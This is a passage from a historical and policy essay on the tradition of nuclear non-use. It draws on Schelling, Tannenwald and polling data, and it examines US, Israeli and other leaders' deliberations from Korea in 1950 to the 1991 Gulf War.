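That assumption is more plausible for nuclear weapons than for most things armies do, because once any nuclear weapon is allowed, there is no obvious place to draw a second line. Time's *The Fear & the Facts*, written during the 1964 campaign, listed the US Army's nuclear weapons, including a howitzer shell equal to between 40 and 100 tons of explosive, a rocket of more than 20 kilotons, others of 100 kilotons or more, and the Pershing missile at over 200, more than 13 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The army called all of them tactical. A rule that allowed the howitzer shell would have no natural stopping point before the Pershing. Cyrus Vance, Johnson's deputy defense secretary, said it was dangerously misleading to call any nuclear weapon "small" or "conventional".

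Schelling described two ways people defended the rule against using even the smallest nuclear weapons. Some felt that anything nuclear was different, and thought that a person who had to ask why would not understand the answer. Others made a slippery-slope argument, sometimes comparing a small nuclear weapon to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. Both groups concluded that nobody would be able to limit nuclear weapons once armies had used them in combat.

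The political scientist Barry O'Neill argues in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* that, for practical purposes, no weapon is semi-nuclear, so nobody needs to dispute whether an explosion was nuclear. That gives two armies a stopping point that each knows the other recognizes. The norm against bombing civilians was strong at the start of the Second World War but soon broke down. It had no such line, since the boundary between a railway yard and the streets around it is less clear than the one between nuclear and conventional explosives.

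The neutron bomb tested how far people would go to protect the line between nuclear and conventional war. It is a very small nuclear weapon whose neutrons can kill at distances where its blast and heat are moderate. Supporters could present it as more humane because it did less damage to cities, though it still killed the people in them. Schelling recalls an intense debate about it in the early 1960s and another under President Carter in the late 1970s, when opposition kept it from being deployed. Opponents argued that it was dangerous because it seemed better than other nuclear weapons. They feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use an ordinary nuclear weapon, which would weaken the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war.

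People made the same argument against peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers proposed using them to dig new river beds in northern Russia, a bypass canal for the Nile and harbors in developing countries. According to Schelling, the decisive objection was that such projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions. He also saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. They gave no argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. For the same reason, he thought the best case for a treaty banning all nuclear tests was symbolic, since ratification by nearly 200 countries would strengthen the convention against use. He never heard anyone make that case when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

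These cases show that people acted as if the line were fragile, but they don't prove that it is. The norm against poison gas largely recovered in Europe after the First World War, and a nuclear tradition might recover too, though Schelling wrote that we do not know whether it could. A second nuclear attack might repeat the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the aversion. Or the weapon might prove effective and seem to have saved lives on both sides, especially if the user confined it to military targets or used it in plain self-defense. On this reasoning, a small, careful nuclear attack could harm the tradition more than a massacre would.

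The same dispute is under way in Washington. Defense Department officials have previewed a push for tactical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). In testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary leading a review of nuclear strategy, says the aim is to give the president more options for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency". Paul Amato argues in *Not Imaginary* (2026) that the gap in deterrence is real and that the United States needs low-yield weapons. In nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), the analyst Joe Cirincione writes that he fears a return to the 1950s, when military leaders planned to use battlefield nuclear weapons early in a conventional war.

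If presidents kept the new weapons only for answering a nuclear attack, the line would stay where it is. But a weapon built for that purpose would also work against a bunker or a tank column in a conventional war. That was also the worry about the neutron bomb. O'Neill also advises governments against even using planning categories that group nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together, such as the Bush administration's "New Triad" of 2002.

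### Forces that make restraint affordable

An army can more easily refrain from using nuclear weapons if it can manage without them. From 1962 the Kennedy administration pressed its NATO allies to build expensive conventional forces so that a war in Europe would not have to become nuclear. Soviet officials denied throughout the 1960s that a non-nuclear war in Europe was possible. Yet the Soviet Union also spent heavily on non-nuclear forces there, especially aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. That investment would have been useless in a war that was bound to turn nuclear.

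Schelling called this build-up the most important arms understanding between East and West until the end of the Soviet Union, except perhaps for the treaty limiting missile defenses. Neither side signed anything, and the Soviet Union denied taking part. He trusted the spending more than the denials, with good reason, since an air force costs far more than a statement. Still, the spending doesn't prove that the Soviet Union was taking part, because it could have wanted such aircraft for wars outside Europe, or for the opening days of a war that it expected to turn nuclear later.

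Strong conventional forces restrain a leader by reducing the military gain from nuclear use, whatever anyone thinks of the act. This is the most plausible way the tradition strengthens with age, because equipment, training and plans build up over decades and no single crisis erases them. But a long record of non-use provides little of this restraint for a government that cannot afford strong conventional forces or has just lost them in battle. The restraint would also weaken if armies began to plan around small nuclear weapons again and let conventional forces shrink, even if the record remained perfect.

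### The leader who ends the record

A leader who used a nuclear weapon now would stand out more than one who did so in 1950, because more than eighty years have passed since Truman used it. O'Neill's work on prestige suggests why that might matter. He found that countries win prestige from achievements with a clear public threshold, such as a moon landing or a supersonic airliner. By his definition, prestige requires people to believe that everyone else also admires the achievement, and a clear threshold gives them that confidence. Disgrace could work the same way, since everyone would know that the leader had ended the longest period of non-use of any major weapon, and would know that others knew it too.

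The longer the record of nuclear non-use, the more a leader's reputation should suffer for breaking it. That prospect would weigh on the many leaders who care about how history will judge them, but it would do little to restrain one who expects to win and then control how the history is written.

### Years without a temptation

The number of years without nuclear use can mislead, because a year in which no leader had a reason to use nuclear weapons does not test the tradition. If each calendar year counts as a trial, the rule of succession gives a chance of use in the next year of 1/21, or 4.8 percent, when Johnson spoke, and 1/83, or 1.2 percent, now. If the trials are Paul's ten wars, the estimate in 1991 was 1/12, or 8 percent, for the next war. The estimates based on calendar years are lower mainly because they count many years that did not test the tradition.

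Historians disagree about which wars count as tests of the tradition. Tannenwald treats the Gulf War of 1991 as a striking case of restraint, but Schelling wrote that "we were spared from temptation" because Iraq did not use its chemical weapons. He thought that if Iraq had killed many American soldiers with them, there would have been strong pressure for a nuclear reply. He also believed that nuclear use in Afghanistan "wouldn't even have been thought of". If so, the lack of discussion could mean either that the tradition was so strong that the temptation never arose or that the tradition was never tested.

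It is also unclear whose record matters. Johnson spoke of "no nation", as though all states shared one record. But the states that refrained from using nuclear weapons up to 1991 were older nuclear powers, and their restraint may be a poor guide to how a state that has just built its first bomb would act. Judged only on its own record, a state that has never been tempted to use nuclear weapons has a 1/2 chance of using them at its first temptation, according to the rule of succession. That figure is less a forecast than a sign of how little we know. Schelling was somewhat reassured by the Soviet example, since few people in the 1950s would have expected Soviet leaders to accept defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

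### Do people forget Hiroshima?

The tradition may also weaken as the people who remember Hiroshima die. Only a few of the oldest Americans remember the bombings, the Pew Research Center notes in *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025). In a 1985 editorial that Schelling quotes, the physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested that people were beginning to treat Hiroshima with religious reverence. He hoped this reverence would outlast living memory, and thought it one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear age.

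Polls offer a partial check, though pollsters have changed the question several times. Days after the bombings, 85 percent of Americans approved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities". Gallup (2005) reports that between 53 and 59 percent approved, looking back, in polls from 1990 to 2005. Pew asked a different question by telephone in 2015, and 56 percent called the bombings justified while 34 percent did not. In 2025, 35 percent called them justified, 31 percent did not, and 33 percent were not sure.

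The fall from 56 to 35 percent in the share of Americans who called the bombings justified exaggerates the change. In 2025 Pew offered "not sure" as an explicit answer, which it had not done in 2015, and let people answer online. Among people who chose a side, that share fell from 62 to 53 percent. Wording alone can make a difference that large. In 1991, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup they approved of the bombings, but 63 percent told a Detroit Free Press survey that the bombings were a justified means of ending the war, according to the Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015). In 1995, 59 percent approved, but 44 percent said they would have ordered the bombings themselves.

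In 2015 and 2024, researchers repeated a question from a November 1945 Roper poll, which allows a cleaner comparison. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) reports the 2024 figures, and *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) gives the fuller breakdown for the earlier years.

| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2015 | 2024 |
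|---|---|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs at all | 4.3% | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated area first, as a warning | 13.8% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| Bombed two cities, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% | 19.4% |

In 1945 a further 22.7 percent wished the United States had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. By 2015 fewer than 3 percent did.

Disapproval of the atomic bombings has grown as living memory of them has faded, contrary to the worry about forgetting. Older Americans, who are closest to the events, are also the most approving. In 2025, 48 percent of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that the bombings were justified, against 27 percent of those under 30. One plausible reason is that older Americans grew up with stories of the war against Japan as well as of the bomb that ended it. In Japan, where most people already condemned the bombings, the share who called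 them justified also fell, from 29 percent in 1991 to 14 percent in 2015.

The new disapproval is shallow, however. When Sagan and Sinclair reminded the people who wanted no bombs that Japan had refused to surrender, only 45.8 percent of them, about 17 percent of the whole sample, chose to end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Among those who had preferred a warning explosion, 82 percent accepted nuclear or conventional attacks on cities once they learned that the warning had failed. In the end, 41 percent of all respondents were willing to use a nuclear bomb on a city, and more than a quarter did not know what they wanted. Some opposition had little to do with the bomb, as 16 percent of respondents gave isolationist reasons. Sagan and Sinclair conclude that the American public has no strong nuclear taboo. Growing dislike of the 1945 bombings is therefore a poor guide to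 how much support a president would lose by using nuclear weapons in a hard war.

### The value of shock

A longer period of non-use also makes the next nuclear attack more frightening, and a government can exploit that fear. If nuclear attacks had been common since 1945, one more would alarm people less. After eight decades without one, a single small explosion might shock an enemy into surrender even if it destroyed very little. Part of the gain from using nuclear weapons therefore grows along with the costs, so a longer tradition could make a leader either more or less likely to use them.

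Leaders can exploit the fear of nuclear weapons without breaking the tradition of non-use. In April 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, President Trump threatened to end Iranian civilization, which many experts took to mean with nuclear weapons. A temporary ceasefire followed. Sharon Squassoni (2026), in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*, judged the threat empty and possibly a ruse to make the ceasefire more dramatic. She thinks that using nuclear weapons in combat would serve no military purpose, but that threatening to use them can be potent. But Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had argued before Trump's threat, in TRT World's *Nuclear brink*, that history shows nuclear threats have not coerced states without the weapons. The ceasefire does not settle the question, because the war had given both sides other reasons to stop.

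On April 23 Trump ruled out a nuclear attack on Iran, saying, "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (Davenport 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). A threat that ends this way gives other governments another example of a leader choosing not to use nuclear weapons. A leader who uses the shock of possible nuclear use as leverage and then holds back probably makes the next nuclear threat easier to ignore.

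## Did leaders who considered nuclear use reason about reputation and precedent?

American leaders who considered using nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1991 often worried about how allies and foreign publics would react. They seldom worried about setting a precedent, and in the 1950s some hoped to set one. Most of the evidence concerns the United States. According to Tannenwald, it has seriously considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other nuclear power. Historians have much less evidence about Israel and the Soviet Union.

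### Korea under Truman

In late November 1950, Chinese armies entered the Korean War in force, and the American and allied troops there faced disaster. At a press conference, Truman accidentally gave the impression that he was actively considering using the atomic bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had military reasons to hold back. They had few bombs, which they wanted to keep for a war in Europe, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. At the end of November they advised against using it except in the most compelling military circumstances, citing world opinion and the risk of a wider war as well as battlefield conditions.

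State Department officials wrote about how using the atomic bomb would affect the United States' reputation. One warned that atomic and conventional bombs might achieve the same military results but that the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different", because the atomic bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Tannenwald also cites a memorandum by Paul Nitze, the department's director of policy planning, as evidence that officials feared losing Asian support in a future war with the Soviet Union. An American diplomat at the United Nations reported complaints that the United States would use weapons of mass destruction against Asians but not Europeans.

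Attlee wanted a say in any decision to use the bomb. *Memorandum for the Record*, by the American diplomat Philip Jessup (1950), records that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment restricting the United States. The next day they left the promise out of the joint communiqué, and later they asked the British to delete it from the minutes, saying that the president had corrected himself. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

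Truman cared enough about Britain's reaction to give Attlee his word, but his government would not commit itself publicly. According to University of Toronto Libraries' *13 December 1950*, Attlee had asked for Canada to be consulted too, and the difference between "inform" and "consult" soon became a point of dispute. Britain was still pressing for consultation in September 1951, when Foreign Secretary Herbert Morrison raised it privately with US Secretary of State Dean Acheson (Jessup, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

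Some American leaders also had moral objections. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to "order the slaughter of 25,000,000" and that he could not order a third world war. Dean Rusk, then assistant secretary of state for the Far East, thought that destroying Chinese cities would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations". He added that the political effect would have been devastating.

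Hardly anyone seems to have feared that using the bomb would encourage others to use it. Schelling recalled that this concern counted for little at the time. His recollection is imperfect evidence, since he mistakenly places Attlee's visit before the September landing at Inchon, but Tannenwald went through the documents and also found "only scant evidence" of such a concern. She thinks it was far from policymakers' minds at least until nuclear proliferation became an issue in the early 1960s. One general, K. D. Nichols, the Pentagon's leading promoter of nuclear weapons, even wanted to use them against the Chinese partly to show that the United States would use any weapon it had.

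### Eisenhower, Dulles and the "tabu"

On 11 February 1953, three weeks after taking office, Eisenhower suggested to his National Security Council that Kaesong would be a good target for tactical atomic weapons. The Korean armistice negotiators had made about 28 square miles around Kaesong immune from attack, and the UN commander reported that the area was now full of enemy troops. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise to mention the idea to the allies yet. Eisenhower replied that if they objected, he might ask them to supply three or more extra divisions in place of the bomb, but he then ruled out discussing weapons with them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records the exchange.

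Eisenhower came closer to an explicit calculation on 31 March. He admitted that Korea had few good tactical targets, but thought atomic weapons would be "worth the cost" if they brought a substantial victory and moved the front line north to the narrow waist of the peninsula. When a civilian consultant urged him to use a couple of them, he said that perhaps he should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He and Dulles agreed that "somehow or other" they had to destroy the "tabu" on the weapons. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting* (1953).

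This is good evidence for the self-interested account. Eisenhower showed no moral objection, and Tannenwald finds that he and Dulles worried far more about public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. He expected to lose his allies' goodwill if he used the bomb. But he described their objection as largely fear for their own cities, so he could have lost their goodwill even if nobody in Europe had thought the bomb immoral.

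Dulles was still complaining in October 1953, when he repeated his "often-expressed view" that the government must manage to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). He would have had no reason to campaign against the taboo if it had not constrained him. His objection was partly financial, since in March he had complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use. Admiral Radford also complained in August that concern for public opinion was holding the United States back.

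The restraint had limits. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China if the armistice talks broke down. As General Collins outlined it, American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan was to take effect the following year, but China agreed to acceptable terms within weeks. The administration had therefore accepted, at least on paper, that the military gain might outweigh the damage to alliances and reputation, though nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have given the order.

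At the October meeting he said the Joint Chiefs could count on nuclear weapons in a general war but should not plan to use them in "minor affairs". He thought that nothing would upset the whole world as much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use them, and he did not want to "knock the coalition over the head". He asked for the allies' views, and Dulles warned against framing the question in a way that invited a refusal. The policy paper that followed nevertheless said that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) reported that the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what this meant.

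In December, Eisenhower met the British and French leaders in Bermuda. Winston Churchill, who had returned as prime minister, predicted "a world-wide revulsion" if the United States used nuclear weapons first, and feared that Soviet bombs would fall on British cities in reply. In his last talk with Eisenhower, however, he seemed more worried about an announcement than about use itself. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Churchill wanted to plan for using the weapons but not to talk about it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). That is Eisenhower's version of a private conversation, and it suited him. If it is accurate, Churchill did not regard the revulsion he predicted as decisive.

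### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

In 1954 Vietnamese forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu, and American officials discussed saving them with three small atomic bombs. Schelling reports McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Dulles and Radford also wanted to make the use of atomic bombs "internationally acceptable". Tannenwald finds that Dulles still saw the taboo as an unfortunate hindrance during the crisis. The United States did not use the bombs, and France lost the battle.

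The following year China threatened Quemoy, a small offshore island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, and in March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Schelling, like Bundy, reads this as exhortation rather than a decision. He also thinks Dulles may have seen Quemoy as a superb chance to end the taboo. Short-range weapons would have hit only attacking troops, at sea or on beaches without civilians, and Schelling guesses that Eisenhower might have authorized their use and that European allies might have approved. China never invaded, so the opportunity did not arise.

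Dulles and Radford seem to have understood as well as Schelling did that a successful use of nuclear weapons would make the next one easier. They counted this as a gain because they thought the United States would be the one using the weapons. Precedent restrains leaders only if they expect nuclear weapons to be used against their own country, or at least would dislike a world in which nuclear use is common.

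Dulles's campaign failed. In 1958 Eisenhower told him that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the policy of relying on nuclear weapons in both large and small wars.

### Vietnam

Bundy later listed targets in Vietnam that relatively small nuclear weapons could have hit decisively, including ports, bridges, railways and airfields. He thought the human losses might have been lower than in the war the United States actually fought. He said fear of a nuclear reply from Russia or China played very little part, if any, in the decision not to use nuclear weapons.

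Johnson's advisers worried more about a conventional war with China, which might force the United States to use nuclear weapons first, with consequences nobody could predict. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk was smaller than the civilian advisers did. In March 1964 they told the civilians that nuclear attacks would have a "far greater probability" of stopping a Chinese offensive than conventional ones. In February 1965 George Ball, the undersecretary of state, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against the Chinese would probably bring irresistible pressure for major Soviet involvement. Ball also feared for the country's reputation, because a nuclear attack would expose the United States to the charge that it would use these weapons "against non-whites only".

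Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that both had agreed. At a conference in 1997 he insisted that non-use in Vietnam had "nothing whatever to do with what the world might have thought", and that he and his colleagues had considered nuclear weapons neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. His testimony directly contradicts the reputational account. Tannenwald finds his claim implausible, since public opinion influenced so many other decisions about the war. McNamara was also speaking almost thirty years later, when a moral reason made him look better than a political one. Rusk, who was secretary of state throughout, gave more mixed reasons, citing fallout, political costs and the destruction of civilians.

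The experience of Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, suggests that the objection did not depend on the damage. In 1965 he described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. One would explode above the battlefield and have only conventional effects on the target, and another would explode in the United States. The planners opposed all of them, and Cohen concluded that detonating any nuclear explosive in anger, anywhere, was "a political taboo". A moral rule about protecting civilians would not explain this reaction, but a rule against any nuclear use would, whether the planners held it for moral reasons or because they feared what others would do once somebody broke it. Cohen was disappointed that he had failed to persuade them, but he had no obvious reason to invent resistance to such an odd idea.

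Johnson's government came closest to a serious study of nuclear use in early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to look at nuclear options, and he wrote afterwards that a few small weapons might have ended the war quickly. Washington soon shut the group down for fear of a leak. Rumors got out anyway and caused an outcry, and Johnson repeatedly asked his generals to assure him that conventional forces could hold the base. By then a staff memorandum had listed turning part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with low-yield weapons as the last of seven measures, though it called the idea "virtually unthinkable".

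Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. He wrote that before his inauguration he had considered bombing North Vietnam's dikes or using nuclear weapons to deliver a "knockout blow", and had rejected both because the domestic and international uproar "would have damaged our foreign policy on all fronts" and made it harder to improve relations with the Soviet Union and China. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few aides planned Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that would have included bombing Hanoi, mining harbors and destroying the main passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, possibly with nuclear weapons. A separate, more secret study examined nuclear attacks on the rail lines to China.

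Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after mass protests against the war in October 1969, and suggested in his memoirs that the worldwide furor had undermined the plan. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, apparently opposed nuclear use mainly because it might cost Nixon the 1972 election. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that Nixon would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done it secretly, as he did when he bombed Cambodia. That is a guess, but it fits a leader restrained by other people's disapproval rather than his own conscience.

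Duck Hook is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons in particular. Most of the plan was conventional, and the protesters opposed the war as a whole and had never heard of the nuclear option. Nixon had also rejected bombing the dikes, which required no nuclear weapon, for the same reasons. The episode shows that he feared an outcry over escalation, but not how much larger the outcry over a nuclear attack would have been. Neither Nixon nor Haldeman nor Kissinger gave precedent as a reason.

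### Israel, the Falklands and Afghanistan

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise and won the first battles. Terrill (2009), in *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East*, argues that they wanted to recover territory and could not have overrun Israel, but that not all of Israel's leaders understood this. Ariel Sharon, then a major general, understood it immediately, while the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the country's existence. Terrill concludes that some leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. He attributes their restraint to an open and professional discussion in which the most reasonable views prevailed, before a decisive battlefield victory on 14 October removed the need for such weapons.

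Terrill relies on published scholarship and investigative reporting because Israel has never fully declared its nuclear arsenal. His explanation does not depend on reputation or precedent. A "reasonable" minister could have argued that the army would recover, that the United States would be furious or that the bomb was wrong, and Terrill does not say which argument won. Schelling says we do not know whether the Israelis would have resisted the temptation to use nuclear weapons on the Egyptian bridgeheads at the Suez Canal if Nixon had already used them in Vietnam.

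He asks the same question about Margaret Thatcher during the Falklands War. Tannenwald's case studies cover only American decisions, and neither scholar quotes a British minister. Britain removed nuclear depth bombs from its task force, but it could have done so because it feared world opinion, feared losing a bomb at sea, or judged that the navy could win without them.

Schelling believed that nobody would even have thought of using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan because he had never read or heard any public discussion of it. This is weak evidence, because the Soviet government did not debate its military options in public. An outsider would probably have heard nothing whether the Politburo had dismissed the idea immediately or examined it for months. The war also offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon.

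### The Gulf War of 1991

During preparations for war with Iraq, Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi units. "We're not going to let that genie loose," Powell replied, by his own account in Time's *My American Journey*. Cheney agreed but was curious what it would take. Powell had the numbers worked out, and they "unnerved" him. Seriously damaging just one armored division dispersed in the desert would have required "a considerable number of small tactical nuclear weapons". He showed Cheney the analysis and then had it destroyed.

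The story supports two explanations, Powell's own objection and the weapons' limited military utility. His genie remark may express fear of a precedent that could not be undone, but he could also have meant escalation in the Gulf or simply that nuclear weapons were unacceptable. The calculation weakens Tannenwald's desert example, though she had in mind massed troops and underground bunkers, which are better targets than a dispersed division. Powell refused before he saw the numbers, so they cannot explain his first reaction, but they gave Cheney a reason to drop the subject.

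Other officials spoke of reputation and the taboo. William Webster, the director of the CIA, said that breaking a 45-year-old taboo would seem so "appalling" that the government should not consider it. A senior army planner said that "you lose the moral high ground if you use one of those stupid things". Military leaders feared that even nuclear threats could break up the coalition against Iraq. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly answered a question about tactical nuclear weapons with "we just don't do things like that", without mentioning any consequences.

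President Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that Bush had decided in December 1990 not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. His officials hid this from Iraq. Two weeks into the war, Vice President Dan Quayle refused to rule out nuclear use, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Desert Storm*. Bush's account suggests that he would have resisted the temptation Schelling feared, but Iraq never tested his decision, and he had nothing to lose by saying afterward that he would have held to it.

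Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking Republican in the House, made the clearest statement about precedent. He warned that if the United States made such weapons legitimate, "our children and grandchildren are going to rue the day", and he did not want to signal to every country that it should "get nuclear weapons as fast as you can". He called the threshold against nuclear use "a very rational strategy in the long run". Senator Tom Harkin, a Democrat, argued that nuclear use offered no significant military advantage, that fallout could harm friendly troops and civilians, that the coalition would fall apart amid a wave of anti-Americanism, and that nuclear weapons would spread. Together they named every term in the inequality set out earlier. The Christian Science Monitor quoted both men in February 1991, and its editorial *Nuclear Option Still Unthinkable* called the precedent "horrific".

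However, Gingrich and Harkin were making a public case and had no part in the decision. Gingrich also believed that precision-guided conventional weapons could beat Iraq decisively, so he was not asking the country to give up much. Representative Dan Burton of Indiana, who expected thousands of American casualties, thought it would be "inhumane" not to consider tactical nuclear weapons before sending troops into a "meat grinder". Voters might have forgiven a president who agreed with Burton. In early January, a Gallup poll that offered "immoral" as the alternative found 24 percent in favor of using nuclear weapons against Iraq to save American lives. In late January, after the fighting had begun and when the question did not mention morality, 45 percent were in favor and 45 percent against.

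### Too little use, or a moral norm?

Mueller's view that nuclear weapons were of little use to commanders explains part of this record. The Joint Chiefs saw few targets in Korea, Eisenhower agreed, and Powell's analysis found that tactical weapons would do surprisingly little damage to a dispersed division. But there were exceptions. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, had the largest American conventional bomb dropped on a dam on the Yalu River, and it barely scarred the dam. He reported that only nuclear weapons would destroy it, but Truman refused to use them. In 1953 the Joint Chiefs doubted that atomic weapons would do much inside Korea but thought their use outside it would be "highly advantageous". Bundy's list of Vietnamese targets is another exception.

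Judgements of the bomb's usefulness were also linked to attitudes towards it. Tannenwald notes that people who favored using it in Korea tended to find suitable targets, while opponents tended to find none, and few argued that good targets existed but the bomb should not be used. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins research group told the American command that there were many large "targets of opportunity", but that hardly any troops had trained to use nuclear weapons on a battlefield. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed planning and training, which then made the bomb look less useful. That is plausible in Truman's case, but harder to show than she implies, because a government that expects little from a weapon will also neglect to prepare for it.

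Using nuclear weapons would have brought only a modest military gain in most of these cases, which also limits them as evidence for the self-interested account. If nuclear use would have achieved little, even a small loss of allied support was enough to rule it out. The cases therefore show that the expected losses outweighed a modest gain, but very little about whether they would have outweighed a large one. Israeli leaders in the first days of the 1973 war probably had the most to gain, and theirs is one of the cases where the evidence is thinnest.

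Tannenwald argues that the taboo began as an outside constraint on American leaders and gradually became something they believed in. Officials' language did change between 1953, when Dulles wanted to remove the taboo, and 1991, when senior officials were defending it. Tannenwald quotes Bundy's judgement that the Gulf War had reinforced the tradition of non-use. Truman, McNamara and Sununu expressed objections to nuclear use that went beyond calculations of self-interest.

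But her test favors the taboo. She counts a leader's fear of other people's disapproval as evidence for a moral norm, operating "instrumentally", and she classes the fear of long-term consequences, including precedent, as "materialist". On the definitions used here, Eisenhower and Nixon show reputational cost, and they fit Paul's account as well as hers. The change between 1953 and 1991 also coincides with a change in American interests. Eisenhower saw nuclear weapons as a cheaper substitute for conventional forces, while Bush had overwhelming conventional strength and much to lose if other countries started to use the bomb, so a government that followed its interests would also have come to favor the taboo over those years.

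### Why the archives cannot settle it

Most of these leaders gave several reasons at once and never had to say which one was enough. If allied anger, scarce bombs and moral revulsion all weighed against using the bomb in 1950, we cannot learn from the documents what Truman would have done with plenty of bombs and indifferent allies. Eisenhower in early 1953 is the most informative case because some of the usual reasons for restraint no longer applied. He had far more weapons than Truman had in 1950, did not fear Soviet retaliation much, and wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

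Even private minutes record only what people chose to say in front of colleagues. An official with moral qualms might have talked about allies because generals would take that more seriously. Tannenwald argues that Eisenhower was not bluffing in 1953, since only his advisers were listening, but Schelling left open the possibility that Eisenhower had only "pretended" to belittle the taboo. A president who privately disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons could have sounded tough and blamed his caution on the allies.

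Vanity and hindsight also distort memoirs and interviews. Rusk said that Truman "never spent an instant" thinking about an all-out war on China. That may be true of destroying Chinese cities, but Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off during the first year of the Korean War, and in April 1951 the new commander in Korea received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. Nixon, who liked to sound dangerous, told Time magazine in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president. Kissinger, who had reason to sound responsible, replied that there was "never a concrete occasion or crisis" in which the government had considered using them, although Haldeman remembered him lobbying for nuclear options in 1969.

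The files have gaps. Truman's promise to Attlee survives because the British refused to delete it from their minutes and because Jessup's note, which went into a single copy for the secretary of state's office, was kept. The government withheld Dulles's complaint about spending vast sums on unusable weapons until 1996, and Powell's analysis no longer exists. For Israel and the Soviet Union, the silence could mean that leaders found nuclear use unthinkable, found it useless, or debated it and kept the debate secret. Declassified wargames avoid some of these problems because the players face the same scenario and nobody is defending a real decision.

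| Case | Option | Recorded reasons for restraint | Precedent or proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–51 | Atomic attacks on Chinese forces or territory | Few bombs and targets, wider war, allies, world opinion, Truman's revulsion | Scant evidence |
| Korea, 1953 | Tactical weapons at Kaesong, then a wider attack on China | Allies and world opinion, then a truce | No clear concern |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Three small bombs | The taboo, as Dulles saw it | A possible benefit to Dulles and Radford |
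| Taiwan Strait, 1955 | Nuclear artillery against an invasion | No invasion came | A possible benefit, in Schelling's view |
| Vietnam under Johnson | Strikes on China's army or around Khe Sanh | War with China, charge of racism, public outcry, moral objections | Vague fear of the consequences of first use |
| Vietnam under Nixon | Strikes on mountain passes and rail lines | Protest, re-election, relations with Moscow and Beijing | Not among the reasons given |
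| Israel, 1973 | Unspecified nuclear use | Debate among leaders, then victory in battle | Terrill's explanation does not rest on it |
| Falklands, 1982 | No specific plan in Schelling or Tannenwald | Neither quotes a British minister | Unknown |
| Afghanistan | No specific plan in Schelling or Tannenwald | Schelling infers restraint from silence | Unknown |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Strikes on Iraqi divisions | Coalition, moral standing, many weapons needed | Perhaps Powell's "genie"; explicit only from Gingrich and Harkin in Congress |

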